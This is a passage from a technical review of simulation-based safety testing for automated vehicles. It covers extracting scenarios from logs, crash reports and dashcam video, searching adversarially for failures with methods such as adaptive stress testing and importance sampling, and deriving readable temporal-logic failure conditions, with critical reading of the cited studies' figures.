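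Davidson and colleagues' own method gives a language model a library of 28 small functions, such as "turning" or "changing lanes". The model combines these into a short program that filters the tracks. On a scale from 0 to 100 for finding the right objects at the right times, the method scored 50.1 with tracks from perception software. With the same tracks, a method that looked only at the type of object named in the query scored 19.2. Using human-checked tracks raised the score of Davidson and colleagues' method to 64.8, so tracking errors had lowered it by about 15 points. Errors in translating the query into a program account for the other 35 points, partly because the library had no functions for weather or light. The best programs came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. Newer models probably write better programs, but they can't restore a vehicle that the perception software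 failed to track.

A tester can read the programs, which helps because the common mistakes are easy to overlook in a list of results. While building the test set, the researchers found that a language model often reversed a relation, so a query for bicycles in front of a car returned cars in front of bicycles. In another case, code for "bicycles traveling against traffic" found every bicycle heading the opposite way to the recording car, including those riding correctly on the other side of the road.

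Davidson and colleagues also considered their method too slow for industrial use. *SMc2f* (2026) describes a system that searches in stages, from coarse to fine, to save time. *AutoMine Solution for AV2 2026 Scenario Mining Challenge* (2026) describes a system that runs each program on real logs, summarises the output and has the language model repair the code. The system also uses a model that can interpret images to find details missing from the tracks.

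*nuReasoning* (2026) selects driving clips without a query, using Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to rate them from 1 to 10 for rarity and danger. A clip counts as valuable only if something unusual clearly changed the recording car's behaviour, for example by making it brake or wait. This rule removes many unusual but harmless clips. However, it also misses some that matter for safety validation, because a car that drives straight past a hazard it failed to detect shows no change in behaviour.

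### Crash reports

Crash reports describe events that logs rarely contain, but they are written in prose. To simulate a crash, engineers must identify the road, the actors and the order of their movements, then place them on a digital map and supply speeds and timings.

In *Txt2Sce* (2025), Ji, Feng and colleagues automated most of this. They began with 387 crash reports that companies testing automated cars had filed with California's Department of Motor Vehicles between 2019 and April 2024. A keyword search removed rear-end collisions, leaving 180 reports. A DeepSeek language model then answered questions about how many other road users each crash involved, what type they were, which of seven positions they occupied relative to the automated car, and which of 13 actions they took and in what order. A program picked a matching road at random from a map, and the language model wrote the rest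 of the scenario in OpenSCENARIO, a standard file format for simulators. After merging similar crashes and dropping simple ones, the researchers had 33 starting scenarios.

Three of the researchers checked the results by hand. The language model was right about the number and type of other road users in about 97% of cases, about their positions in 87.8% and about their movements in 90.2%. If errors in position and movement are independent, roughly one description in five would contain at least one. The researchers corrected the errors before generating the simulations, so the simulation results don't show how the language model would perform alone. All 33 simulations ran, and 31 (93.9%) matched their reports. The other two had the timing wrong.

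A simulation can match a crash report and still differ from the crash. Where a report omits a speed, Txt2Sce assumes 6 metres per second (about 22 km/h) for a car and 3 for a bicycle, and it sets the weather to sunny by default. These defaults let the simulation run, but they are not evidence about the crash. Objects the report doesn't mention, such as a parked van that blocked a driver's view, will be missing from the simulation.

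Txt2Sce then varies the starting scenarios by changing speeds, paths, vehicle types, weather and traffic lights or by inserting obstacles. It adds one element at a time, so engineers can see which addition made the system fail. Ji and colleagues ran 1,832 of the 4,373 resulting scenarios on Autoware, an open-source driving system, and counted 1,788 unexpected behaviours. Most (1,143) were rough driving, such as abrupt turns, and 179 were collisions.

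Comparing related scenarios also exposed faults in the code. When the car started in the opposite lane, two of Autoware's planning modules selected different paths, and the car never set off. The statistics on conditions are harder to interpret. Rain or fog was present in 73.7% of collisions, but Txt2Sce tries every type of weather, so rain and fog were probably common in the harmless runs too.

Crash reports are a poor source of occurrence rates because many crashes go unreported. *Integrated Scenario-based Analysis* (2024) compares US crash records with a study that fitted ordinary drivers' cars with instruments. The crash rate in the instrumented cars was about ten times the rate of involvement in recorded non-fatal crashes. This factor is rough because the two rates measure slightly different things, but that difference is too small to explain the whole gap. Researchers can add further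 distortion when they choose which reports to use. Txt2Sce discarded more than half of its reports because they described rear-end collisions, so the mix of its 33 scenarios can't be used to estimate the mix of crashes on California's roads.

### Video and attention maps

Dashcam video shows crashes directly, without a written description. A program must first find the critical moment, and then a person or another program must describe it.

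In *Vision Transformer for Detecting Critical Situations and Extracting Functional Scenario*, Kang and colleagues (2022) used four-second clips of crashes in six Taiwanese cities. They sorted the frames into four classes: normal driving, the last second before a collision, the collision, and its aftermath. They then trained a vision transformer, a neural network that divides an image into patches (here 49) and computes an attention score for each.

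The network classified 94% of test frames correctly, but this may overstate how well it would do on new crashes. The researchers describe an 80/20 split of 24,740 frames into training and test sets. If they split them frame by frame, nearly identical images from one clip could be in both sets. The warning also comes late, since the pre-collision class covers only the final second before impact.

To extract a scenario, Kang and colleagues overlaid the attention scores on successive frames. In normal driving the scores were low everywhere. Just before a collision they concentrated on the vehicles involved, and then this focus faded. A person used the highlighted objects to fill in a form based on the PEGASUS layers, covering the road, the location and each vehicle's movement. One result was a functional scenario in which a two-wheeler cuts in and hits a car that is slowing down ahead. The researchers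 could not produce a logical scenario because ordinary video did not provide exact speeds or distances.

Kang and colleagues treat the highlighted objects as probable causes of the crash, which involves two assumptions. One is that the network classified the frame as it did because of those objects. They report no test of this. A simple test would be to paint out the two-wheeler and see whether the network still predicts a collision, then paint out an equally large patch of empty road for comparison.

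The closest published test was done on a different network. *DRIVE* (2021) describes a model that predicts accidents from video using an attention map. When its developers removed the map's influence, or inverted it so that the model gave the most weight to regions it normally gave the least, the predictions got worse. This shows that the model depends on its attention map, but the result is an average over many videos, so it doesn't establish that any single map is reliable. *Attentional Bottleneck* (2020), which studies a network that drives a car, includes examples in which the map failed to show the correct cause of the car's behaviour.

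The other assumption is that an object that helps predict a crash also caused it. Two cars about to touch are a strong sign of a collision, whatever brought them there. In one of the Taiwanese clips, a driver had run a red light, and a scenario that included both cars but no traffic light would leave out the reason for the crash. For now, the maps are best used to show a person which part of a video to examine, and that person still has to work out what happened.

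### Choosing a source

| | Driving logs | Crash reports | Dashcam video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realism | Measured movements in ordinary traffic | Real crashes with assumed speeds and roads | Real crashes from one viewpoint |
| Rare events | Few, even in large logs | Every report | Many, in crash collections |
| Detail | Speeds and distances many times a second | Order of events, sometimes the reason | Layout, light and weather, but no exact distances |
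| Occurrence rates | Yes, for common events | No, because many crashes go unreported | No, because people choose which clips to share |
| Main cost | Sensor cars, storage and computing | Checking and correcting the text extraction | Labelling frames and interpreting them |

Crash reports and driving logs work best together. A crash report can provide a scenario, such as a two-wheeler cutting in on a slowing car, and logs can then provide realistic speeds and gaps, along with the rate of similar but harmless events.

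Even a perfectly extracted scenario can produce false failures when replayed, because the recorded road users repeat what they did around the original driver, whatever the tested system does. Suppose a third car in the worked cut-in example was following 20 metres behind the recording car, also at 30 metres per second. The human driver did not brake, but the tested system brakes at 5 metres per second squared for two seconds and then holds 20 metres per second. The replayed follower keeps its recorded speed and hits the tested car three seconds after the braking began. A real driver would almost certainly have slowed down, so the collision is a false failure.

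Replay can also hide a real failure. If a recorded driver slowed to let the human driver pull out, the replayed car will slow at the same moment, even if the tested system pulls out where that driver could not have seen it. Engineers can replace recorded road users with simulated drivers that react, but the outcome then depends partly on how realistic those drivers are.

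## Generating adversarial tests by search

A logical scenario has too many concrete versions to run them all, and in most of them nothing goes wrong. A search program uses the results of earlier runs to choose later ones. Pass/fail results can't guide the search until a run fails, so engineers add a danger score, such as the smallest gap between the vehicles or the robustness score of a rule.

### Three goals

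In the left turn, the oncoming vehicle starts 80 metres away at 14 metres per second, and the automated car needs 4.5 seconds to clear the lane. Suppose that at the start of each second the oncoming driver either holds speed, with probability 0.9, or accelerates at 2 metres per second squared for that second, with probability 0.1. Five such choices make 32 sequences. The cars collide only if the driver accelerates in each of the first three seconds. The last two choices make no difference, so four of the 32 sequences end in a collision.

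*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss et al., 2020) separates three goals. Let *x* be a sequence of disturbances and *p*(*x*) its probability in real traffic.

| Goal | Definition | In the left turn | Usual methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find any failure (falsification) | Any *x* that makes the system fail | Any of the four sequences, even one with probability 0.00001 | Evolutionary search, fuzzing, gradients, language models |
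| Find the most likely failure | The failing *x* with the highest *p*(*x*) | Accelerate for three seconds, then hold: 0.1³ × 0.9² = 0.00081 | Adaptive stress testing |
| Estimate the failure probability | The sum of *p*(*x*) over every failing *x* | 0.001 | Importance sampling |

A developer looking for faults can start with the first goal. The second helps a team decide what to repair first, and the third matters for approving a release. The second and third goals require a believable *p*(*x*), but the first does not.

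*Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) points out that searches for single failures tend to converge on one failure, usually the most likely or most severe, and leave the rest unexplored. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) therefore recommends the third goal, estimating the probability of failure, because a method that maps where failures lie will also find individual failures and can then pick out the most likely. This makes sense when a team can do enough runs and trusts its probabilities.

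### Adaptive stress testing

Some failure is nearly always possible. For example, an oncoming driver can swerve into an autonomous car's lane at the last moment, but engineers learn little from simulating this. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) therefore searched for the most likely path to a failure in an aircraft collision-avoidance system.

The search is modeled as a Markov decision process, in which an agent repeatedly observes a state, takes an action and receives a reward. The agent controls the car's surroundings rather than the car itself.

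- The state is the situation in the simulator, including positions, speeds and the internal state of the driving software. If the simulator hides some of this, the agent can work from the history of its own actions.
- The action is the disturbance for the next time step. In a common crosswalk experiment, it consists of six numbers per pedestrian: acceleration in two directions, and errors in the car's measurements of the pedestrian's position and velocity.
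- The simulator applies the disturbance, lets the driving software respond and computes the next state.

The reward makes the agent look for likely failures. In the version set out by Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, it has three cases:

- 0 if the system has just failed
- −α − β*d* if time runs out without a failure
- log *p*(*x* | *s*), the log-probability of the disturbance *x* in state *s*, at every other step

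Here α is a large penalty, often 10,000 or more, and *d* is an optional hint, such as the final distance between car and pedestrian. The hint leads the agent towards near misses before it has found any collision. Because adding logarithms is the same as multiplying probabilities, the total reward of a failing run is the log-probability of its whole sequence. These are the totals for the left turn, without the hint:

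| Other driver | Result | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerates for three seconds, then holds speed | Collision | 3 ln 0.1 + 2 ln 0.9 = −7.1 |
| Accelerates for all five seconds | Collision | 5 ln 0.1 = −11.5 |
| Holds speed throughout | No collision | 5 ln 0.9 − 10,000 = −10,000.5 |

The reward ranks any collision above any safe run, and a likely collision above an unlikely one, as long as the penalty for ending a run without a collision is large enough. In a long run with many disturbances, the log-probabilities can add up to thousands, and with a small penalty the agent would get a higher reward by letting the car drive safely.

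The two common kinds of solver are Monte Carlo tree search and deep reinforcement learning. Monte Carlo tree search builds a tree of disturbance sequences. At each branch it mostly follows the choices with the best results so far but sometimes tries neglected ones, then completes the run with random disturbances. For simulators that hide their state, Lee and colleagues adapted the method so that the agent chooses seeds for the random number generator, since the same seeds always reproduce the same run. Deep reinforcement learning trains a neural network to choose a disturbance for each state, and the network can apply what it learned in one situation to similar ones. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) reports that, on road vehicles, deep reinforcement learning found more probable failures than tree search, and found them more efficiently. The early version of this solver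 needed access to the simulator's internal state and a separate search for each starting position. *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (Koren and Kochenderfer, 2019) presents a solver without either restriction.

The estimated likelihood of a failure is only as accurate as the probabilities assigned to the disturbances. Lee and colleagues assume that disturbances at different times are independent, as the left-turn example does, but real drivers who start accelerating usually continue. If a driver who accelerated in one second does so in the next with probability 0.8, three seconds of acceleration have a probability of 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.064, or 64 times the earlier figure. A search that assumes independence would still find this collision, but engineers might rank it far too low.

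Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, found two further weaknesses in the search at a simulated crosswalk. Many of the collisions it found were unavoidable, and it kept finding the same ones. With two cars and two pedestrians, it mostly found one event, in which the leading car stopped well before the crosswalk and a pedestrian walked up to the car. To address the first weakness, they rewarded only collisions before which the car had broken a set of driving rules. The search then found cases such as a car that never braked because of sensor noise. To address the second, they added a bonus for failures whose paths lay far from those of earlier failures.

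Lee and colleagues also describe a variant for comparing two versions of a system. The agent runs the same kind of search on both versions in parallel and gets the highest reward when the new version fails and the old one does not. This suits teams that release software often and want to know what an update has broken.

### Importance sampling

The simplest way to estimate a failure probability is to draw disturbances at their real frequencies and count failures. With a probability of 0.001, there is a 50% chance that 700 runs will contain no failure at all. Importance sampling draws disturbances from another distribution, *q*(*x*), in which failures are more common, and corrects for this afterwards:

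estimated failure probability = (1/*N*) × sum over all *N* runs of [ *p*(*x*) / *q*(*x*) ] × *fail*(*x*)

*fail*(*x*) is 1 if the run failed and 0 if it did not. The ratio *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*) is the weight of the run.

Suppose engineers make the other driver accelerate through the first three seconds in one run in seven, when the true probability is 0.001. Each of these runs has a weight of 0.001 ÷ (1/7) = 0.007. About 100 of 700 runs then end in a collision, and the estimate is 100 × 0.007 ÷ 700 = 0.001. The raw share of failures, one in seven, would overstate the failure rate by a factor of 143. The weighted estimate typically misses the true value by about 9%. Ordinary sampling would need some 117,000 runs to be as accurate.

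The saving depends on knowing where the failures are. Suppose heavy spray hides the oncoming vehicle in 2 turns out of 1,000 and always causes a crash, which raises the true failure probability to 0.003. If the engineers include spray in only one run in 10,000, each such run has a weight of 20. There is a 93% chance that none of the 700 runs contains spray, in which case the estimate stays near 0.001 and the engineers can't tell from the data that it is wrong. If one run does contain spray, the estimate jumps to about 0.03. Large weights are a warning sign, and the survey by Corso and colleagues lists remedies such as limiting the weights or combining the estimate with one from ordinary sampling, but these help only if some runs reach the neglected failures.

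The best *q* would produce only failures, each in proportion to its real probability, but constructing it requires knowing the overall failure probability, which is what the engineers want to estimate. Practical methods approximate it in rounds. The cross-entropy method runs a batch, selects the most dangerous runs, shifts *q* towards them and repeats. Subset simulation splits a rare event into a chain of more common ones. In the left turn, it could estimate three probabilities of 0.1, one for each second of acceleration, and multiply them.

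No estimator can correct a wrong *p*. Two ways of fitting the same German cut-in data gave collision probabilities that differed by a factor of 40. More simulated runs would have made each estimate more precise without resolving that difference.

### Evolutionary search and fuzzing

A genetic algorithm starts with a set of random tests, runs them and keeps the most dangerous. It then creates new tests by combining values from two old ones (crossover) and changing some values at random (mutation). Fuzzing, a term from software testing, means running a program on many randomly altered inputs. Driving fuzzers alter positions, speeds and routes, and often select tests by danger score, as a genetic algorithm does.

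Crossover can combine parameter values in ways that no driver does. For example, it could pair the shortest gap among the six invented cut-ins with the highest closing speed, causing a crash that there was no reason to expect from the log.

A population of tests also tends to fill up with versions of the same crash. To counter this, *Diverse Safety-Critical Scenario Generation for Automated Vehicles* (Javanmardi, Rajesh and colleagues, 2026) groups tests into "species" and carries the most dangerous member of each into the next generation. The usual version of this algorithm groups tests by their parameter values, but this one compares the most critical moment of each run, using the angle between the two cars' headings and the direction of the other car as seen from the tested one. These features separate a rear-end crash from a side impact, regardless of the cars' speeds.

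They compared the two versions at an intersection and a roundabout, with 500 tests per generation, 60 generations and ten repetitions. In the repetition they describe in detail, their version found four distinct crash scenarios at the intersection, while the usual version found six scenarios of only two kinds. At the roundabout, their version found three distinct scenarios and the usual version found nine of two kinds.

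The experiment is a fair demonstration of the search, but it doesn't test driving software, because the tested car travels at a fixed 5 metres per second and never reacts. Part of the contrast also comes from the set-up. Two of the three parameters are the times at which the cars enter, and delaying both by a second produces the same crash with different parameter values, which the usual version can count as new. The researchers measured diversity with the same features that their algorithm uses for grouping, so an advantage on that measure was likely. The search also takes about 30,000 runs, which is a lot for so small a problem, since a grid with 30 values for each parameter takes 27,000. A more meaningful test would use a scenario with ten or twenty parameters and a car that brakes.

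### Gradients, learned traffic and language models

A gradient shows how a small shift in each point of another vehicle's path would change the danger score. The program moves every point a little in the direction that most increases the score, then repeats. This needs far fewer trials than changing the path at random, but the score must be a smooth function of the path. Black-box driving software doesn't provide a gradient, so researchers often compute it from the geometry of the paths alone.

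Learned traffic models get their realism from recordings. To build a diffusion model, developers add noise to recorded trajectories and train a network to remove it. The network can then turn pure noise into a new trajectory, step by step, and a program can steer each step towards danger. *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Song, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reviews 91 studies that use such models or language models. The common problems it identifies include heavy computing requirements and poor results for situations that are rare in the training data. The second problem is serious for safety testing because dangerous situations are rare in nearly all driving data.

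Language models can propose a threat in words, such as a pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked truck. *Adversarial Generation and Collaborative Evolution of Safety-Critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) presents ScenGE, which combines such proposals with gradients. Liu and colleagues published the paper at the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence in March 2026.

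ScenGE starts with a one-sentence description of a harmless scene. A language model retrieves relevant material from a collection of 27 traffic rules, 100 driving-test questions and 14 types of pre-crash situation, then invents one road user who endangers the car. It writes the result as a program for CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. A second stage adds ten background vehicles, selects the four whose movements matter most to the car and the threatening road user, and adjusts their paths using gradients. The objective rewards paths that bring these vehicles closer to the car and block its view of the threat, and penalises jerky movement.

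Liu and colleagues generated 800 scenarios with each of six methods and tested three driving agents trained by reinforcement learning.

| Method | Share of runs with a collision |
|---|---|
| ScenGE | 82.0% |
| ChatScene (also uses a language model) | 75.1% |
| Carla Scenario Generator | 49.3% |
| Adversarial Trajectory Optimization | 44.0% |
| AdvSim | 41.7% |
| Learning-to-Collide | 40.1% |

The 31.96% improvement given in the abstract is the difference in percentage points between ScenGE and the average of the other five. ScenGE beat ChatScene, the best of them, by 6.9 points, but did slightly worse than ChatScene in two of the eight base scenarios. Adjusting more background vehicles did not always help. Adjusting six lowered the collision rate to 78.1%, perhaps because the disorder made the agents drive more cautiously.

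LMDrive, a stronger driver that uses a large language model, had much less trouble. It scored 87.7 on its usual scale in harmless scenes, 83.7 with the invented threat and 80.4 with the background vehicles as well. The last two averages vary by about five points either way, so adding the background vehicles may have had little effect. Liu and colleagues also staged two of the scenarios with a real vehicle on a closed road, 15 times each. The vehicle reacted too late to a hidden pedestrian in 11 runs and failed to avoid an accelerating scooter during a left turn in nine. These runs show that the danger does not come only from the simulator. Having a careful human driver attempt the scenarios would help show how demanding they are.

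### Aggressive and realistic at once

A search rewarded only for collisions will eventually produce drivers who try to hit the car being tested. Every family of methods needs a safeguard against this, and each safeguard has a gap.

Adaptive stress testing penalises the agent for unlikely disturbances, so how well it works depends on the probability model. Evolutionary searches usually rely on a permitted range for each parameter, but a combination of permitted values can still be unrealistic. Gradient methods limit acceleration and penalise sudden movements, but these constraints still allow a driver to steer smoothly into another car. Diffusion models stay close to recorded traffic, but less so when they are guided more strongly towards danger. Language models can draw on traffic rules and crash statistics, but a threat that sounds plausible may require impossible timing.

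Some researchers add hard limits and discard every test that breaks them. *KG-ASG* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) allows one vehicle to cause the collision. Up to two others may restrict the tested car's room to escape but may not hit it. It also rejects tests in which the other vehicles leave the road, ignore signals or move in physically impossible ways. In scenes rebuilt from Waymo's recordings, 92.6% of attacks succeeded without the traffic and physical limits and 92.4% with them, so the limits barely reduced the success rate in this experiment. However, the tested car was replaying its recorded drive and could not brake or swerve in response. When it could react, Wang and colleagues had to revise attacks that it had avoided, which raised the success rate by 7 to 14 percentage points, depending on the driving software.

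The collision rates of 92.6% and 82% come from experiments with different simulators, starting scenes and cars, and only one of the cars reacted, so they don't show that KG-ASG is the better method. Even on identical cars, a method may have a higher collision rate because it produces more unavoidable crashes or repeats one fault hundreds of times. A useful comparison would use the same system and the same number of runs for each method, then count the distinct failures that a competent driver could have avoided.

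### Problems with common practice

In *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) use figures from several studies to argue that most published methods do not measure what their users think they measure. Other vehicles were to blame for 151 of the 192 accidents generated by the tool AV-Fuzzer. In a test with vehicles placed at random and moving at constant speed, other vehicles were to blame for all 1,109 accidents. Another tool, DoppelTest, produced 52 accidents from 330 scenarios, but only four were distinct.

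Easy tests can mislead as well. Suppose the tested car and another vehicle approach a merge at the same speed, and they collide only if both are within 5 metres of the merge point at the same time. If one starts more than 10 metres further away than the other, they can't collide even if the car ignores the other vehicle, so passing this test is no evidence of good driving. Li and colleagues would count only tests in which the car must change its speed to pass.

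Their most troubling finding is that a driving system can pass a hard test and then fail an easier one, which nearly all testing of difficult cases assumes won't happen. They tested eight openly available driving systems at merges, lane changes and intersections, then moved the other vehicles further away, which leaves the car more safe options, and checked whether it still passed. Five of the eight failed easier versions of tests they had passed. Apollo crashed in 3.9% of its lane-change tests after passing harder versions, and waited without reason in 12.7% of its merges. The four systems that use a single neural network to turn sensor input into driving commands each had such crashes in one or two types of scenario, at rates between 1.7% and 7.3%. LMDrive merged safely ahead of a vehicle 35 metres away, but stopped and waited when the researchers added another vehicle 10 metres behind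 that one.

Braking was inconsistent too. Apollo needs 26 metres more to stop when it starts at 27.5 metres per second than when it has slowed to that speed from 30, with nothing else changed. Seven of the eight systems had some inconsistency of this kind. A safe simulated run therefore doesn't show that the system would be safe if it started from a situation partway through the run, although most measures of coverage rely on that assumption.

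The percentages are not failure rates on the road, because Li and colleagues placed many tests close to the limit of what the car could do, and commercial systems may behave more consistently. Still, if a car collides at 77 and 83 metres and is safe at 90, engineers writing failure conditions have to sample both between 77 and 83 metres and beyond 90, because the car may be safe at some distances in the first range and collide at some in the second.

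Li and colleagues propose short tests in which the other vehicle has priority, obeys the rules and drives at the speed limit. If the tested car needs 3 seconds to reach the crossing point and the limit is 14 metres per second, it can go first only when the other vehicle is at least 42 metres away. Tests with the other vehicle closer or farther than 42 metres then show whether the tested car judges the gap correctly, and it is possible for the car to pass every test.

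This removes most unfair tests, but also some fair ones. On a road with a 50 km/h limit, the driver who accelerates in the left turn is speeding, so the proposal would exclude that collision. Real drivers do speed up, though, and a careful driver turning left would allow for it. It is better to run such tests and judge separately whether the car could have prevented the crash.

### Choosing a method

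The choice of search method depends first on the goal. A team that needs a failure rate should use importance sampling and spend much of its effort estimating the probabilities. If it has rough probabilities and wants to know what to repair, adaptive stress testing is the better choice. A team with no probabilities can search for any failure, but it should not report the share of failing tests as a failure rate.

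Access to the simulator then narrows the options:

| What the simulator allows | Suitable search | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Only a score at the end of each run | Evolutionary search or Bayesian optimisation | Becomes much harder as runs get longer |
| Resetting and advancing step by step | Adaptive stress testing with deep reinforcement learning | Needs many runs, and training can be unstable |
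| Saving and restoring any moment | Tree search or path planning | Long runs need very large trees |
| Gradients of the danger score | Gradient-based changes to paths | Tends to find failures close to the starting scenario |

Path planning here means growing a tree of reachable situations until a branch reaches a failure. This saves time because many runs share the same beginning.

The choice of search method often depends on how long each run takes. A search with 30,000 runs takes 50 minutes if each lasts a tenth of a second, and about three weeks if each lasts a minute. For slow simulators, Bayesian optimisation is usually worth trying first. It fits a fast statistical model to the scores so far and uses that model to pick the next run. Teams can also search in a simple simulator and repeat only the failures in a detailed one, but this may miss failures that the simple one cannot produce.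 With three or four parameters and a fast simulator, a grid may be enough.

Any of these methods is worth comparing with random testing over the same number of runs. If random tests find as many distinct failures, the search has added nothing. Most of these methods return failures as lists of numbers, unlike searches that produce a readable formula.

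## Searching for failure conditions that people can read

Adaptive stress testing returns a single failing run, which someone then has to interpret. Corso and Kochenderfer search for a readable condition directly. Their program tries formulas in signal temporal logic (STL), simulates runs that satisfy each one, and keeps the formulas whose runs end in likely failures. In one of their crosswalk experiments, a failing run consists of about 90 numbers, six for each of 15 time steps, while the formula that describes it contains two numbers. Corso's doctoral thesis, *Algorithms for black-box safety validation* (2021), motivates this search by noting that sampling methods find examples of failures but don't provide the high-level description that comes with a scenario.

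### How the search scores a formula

Let φ be a formula and *p*(*x*) the probability of a run's disturbances *x*. The aim is to find the φ that maximises

the average of *p*(*x*) over runs that satisfy φ, given that all of them end in failure

The program can't check every run that satisfies a formula, so it simulates *N* of them and computes

score(φ) = (1/*N*) × sum over the *N* runs of *p*(*x*) × *fail*(*x*)

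where *fail*(*x*) is again 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. This relaxes the original aim. A formula can win even if most of its runs are safe, as long as no other formula scores higher.

The formulas come from a grammar, a set of rules for building expressions out of typed parts:

- A condition on the whole run is "always" or "eventually" applied to a time interval and a condition on single steps. "And", "or" and "not" can combine several of these.
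- A condition on single steps compares a disturbance with a value, using ≤, ≥ or =. The same three words can combine these too.
- Times and values come from permitted ranges.

To create a formula, the program starts with an empty slot for a condition on the whole run and fills each slot with a randomly chosen rule until no empty slots are left. Corso and Kochenderfer limit formulas to ten levels of nesting. A formula within that limit can still contain more than a hundred comparisons, and the score doesn't favour short formulas.

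Genetic programming then improves the formulas. It works like the genetic algorithms used to search for dangerous tests, except that it recombines expressions instead of lists of numbers. Corso and Kochenderfer used 1,000 formulas and 30 generations. At each step, the program copies the best formula from a random subset (probability 0.3), replaces part of one formula with a part from another (0.3), or replaces a part with a newly generated one (0.4). A part can only replace another of the same type, so a time can't replace a disturbance.

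### One formula, step by step

The following formula comes from one of the left-turn experiments, in which each time step lasts 0.18 seconds:

□[0,0.36] (the other car toggles its turn signal, or it brakes hard)

Corso and Kochenderfer read the interval as the first two time steps. If the program simply simulated ordinary traffic and waited for a run that satisfied the formula, it would need about 250,000 runs for each match, because the two disturbances are rare. It therefore works backwards from the formula to the values it must impose:

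1. The whole formula has to be true.
2. "Always" is true only if the part in brackets is true at both steps. Later steps remain free.
3. "Or" needs only one side to be true, so the program picks a side at random for each step. Suppose it picks the signal for the first step and braking for the second.
4. The program fixes these two disturbances and draws all the others at their ordinary frequencies. In most runs, nothing else unusual happens.
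5. It simulates the run. If the cars collide within nine steps and the other seven are undisturbed, the run scores 0.001 × 0.001 × 0.976⁷, or about 8.4 × 10⁻⁷. If they don't collide, it scores zero.
6. It repeats this for *N* runs and averages the scores.

Similar rules cover the other operators. For "eventually", the program picks one step in the interval and requires the condition to hold there. To make an "and" false, it makes one side false and leaves the other free. At each stage it constrains the run as little as possible, so the rest stays close to ordinary traffic.

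The random choice in the third step can distort the results. Suppose a formula allows either a moderate or a hard acceleration, and the moderate one is ten times as common in traffic. If the program picks each half the time, hard acceleration will be heavily overrepresented, and the share of failing runs won't match the share on the road. The problem doesn't arise in the formula above because both disturbances are equally rare.

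For continuous disturbances, the program turns comparisons into upper and lower limits and samples values between them. Corso and Kochenderfer modelled a pedestrian's acceleration as a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over whole curves, so that the acceleration would not jump between steps. The program can sample curves from this distribution that stay within the limits.

### Three left turns

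The tested car in the left-turn experiments follows a standard car-following model, with added rules that predict oncoming traffic from turn signals and right of way. The other driver does nothing unusual in 97.6% of steps. Moderate acceleration and moderate braking, both at 1.5 metres per second squared, each have a probability of 0.01 per step. Hard acceleration and hard braking, both at 3 metres per second squared, each have a probability of 0.001, as do toggling the turn signal and changing the intention to turn.

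Corso and Kochenderfer compared their formulas with importance sampling that chose all seven options equally often.

| | Left turn 1 | Left turn 2 | Left turn 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other car at the start | 29 m away at 10 m/s | 29 m away at 20 m/s | 43 m away at 29 m/s |
| Tested car's normal behaviour | Turns first | Waits | Waits |
| Other car's behaviour in the best formula | Accelerates hard in the first two steps | Toggles its turn signal in the first step | Toggles its signal or brakes hard in each of the first two steps |
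| Failures with the formula | 96.8% | 99.4% | 16.4% |
| Failures with importance sampling | 0.8% | Printed as 9.20 | 0.18% |

The 9.20 (± 3.63) for left turn 2 can't be a failure rate, because a rate can't exceed 1. It could be a percentage, or be missing an exponent and mean 0.92%. Both readings fit the paper's statement that the formulas produced at least ten times as many failures, but the advantage would be 108-fold if the figure is a percentage and 11-fold if it is missing an exponent.

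The formula for left turn 1 shows that the planner commits to a turn based on the other car's initial speed. Two steps of hard acceleration add only about 1.1 metres per second to that speed, but they put the other car roughly 2 metres further along by the time of the collision, 1.98 seconds into the run. The planner had left almost no margin, so engineers might start by requiring a larger gap.

In left turn 2, the other driver signals a turn but drives straight on. The tested car relies on the signal, starts its own turn and causes a collision. This is the most useful of the three results because it reveals a specific false assumption in the planner, and the remedy is fairly clear. The planner should not rely on the other car's signal until that car slows down or starts turning.

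The formula for left turn 3 is harder to use. Corso and Kochenderfer describe the failure as similar to the one in left turn 2, but five out of six runs that satisfy the formula are safe. This may be partly because the formula covers four sequences that affect the signal differently. If the other car toggles its signal in both steps, the signal comes on and then goes off in the next step. If it brakes in both steps, the signal never comes on. Testing the four sequences separately would show which cause collisions, and engineers could then drop the rest from the formula.

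Even the 96.8% for left turn 1 depends on what happens after the second step. About one in 49 importance-sampling runs, or ten in 500, should begin with two hard accelerations, but the failure rate of 0.8% means that only four in 500 failed. The numbers are small, but later disturbances, such as a slowdown, probably often prevented the collision. The full condition is therefore that the other car accelerates hard twice and then drives normally.

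### Two pedestrian crossings

In the crosswalk experiments, the car starts 35 metres from the crosswalk at 11.7 metres per second. A pedestrian starts 4 metres from the centre of the lane and walks towards it at 1.5 metres per second. The car should stop. As in the crosswalk experiment for adaptive stress testing, the disturbances are the pedestrian's acceleration and the car's measurement errors. The second experiment uses larger measurement errors than the first.

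Every run that satisfied the winning formulas failed, compared with 13% and 8% of runs under importance sampling with doubled standard deviations. The formula for the first crossing is

□ (*a*ₓ = 0.019 and *a*ᵧ = −0.026)

where *a*ₓ and *a*ᵧ are the pedestrian's accelerations along and across the road, in metres per second squared. According to Corso and Kochenderfer, this acceleration makes the pedestrian enter the street and collide with the car just as it passes. But the accelerations are tiny. Over the three seconds of the run, they change the pedestrian's speed by less than 0.1 metres per second, so the formula describes someone crossing at an almost steady walk. The car covered the 35 metres in about three seconds, which means that on average it hardly slowed down.

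An engineer should therefore rerun the test with both accelerations set to zero. If the car still hits the pedestrian, it fails at an ordinary crossing, without any rare disturbance. If it stops, the failure depends on differences of a few hundredths of a metre per second squared, and the exact values in the formula explain very little.

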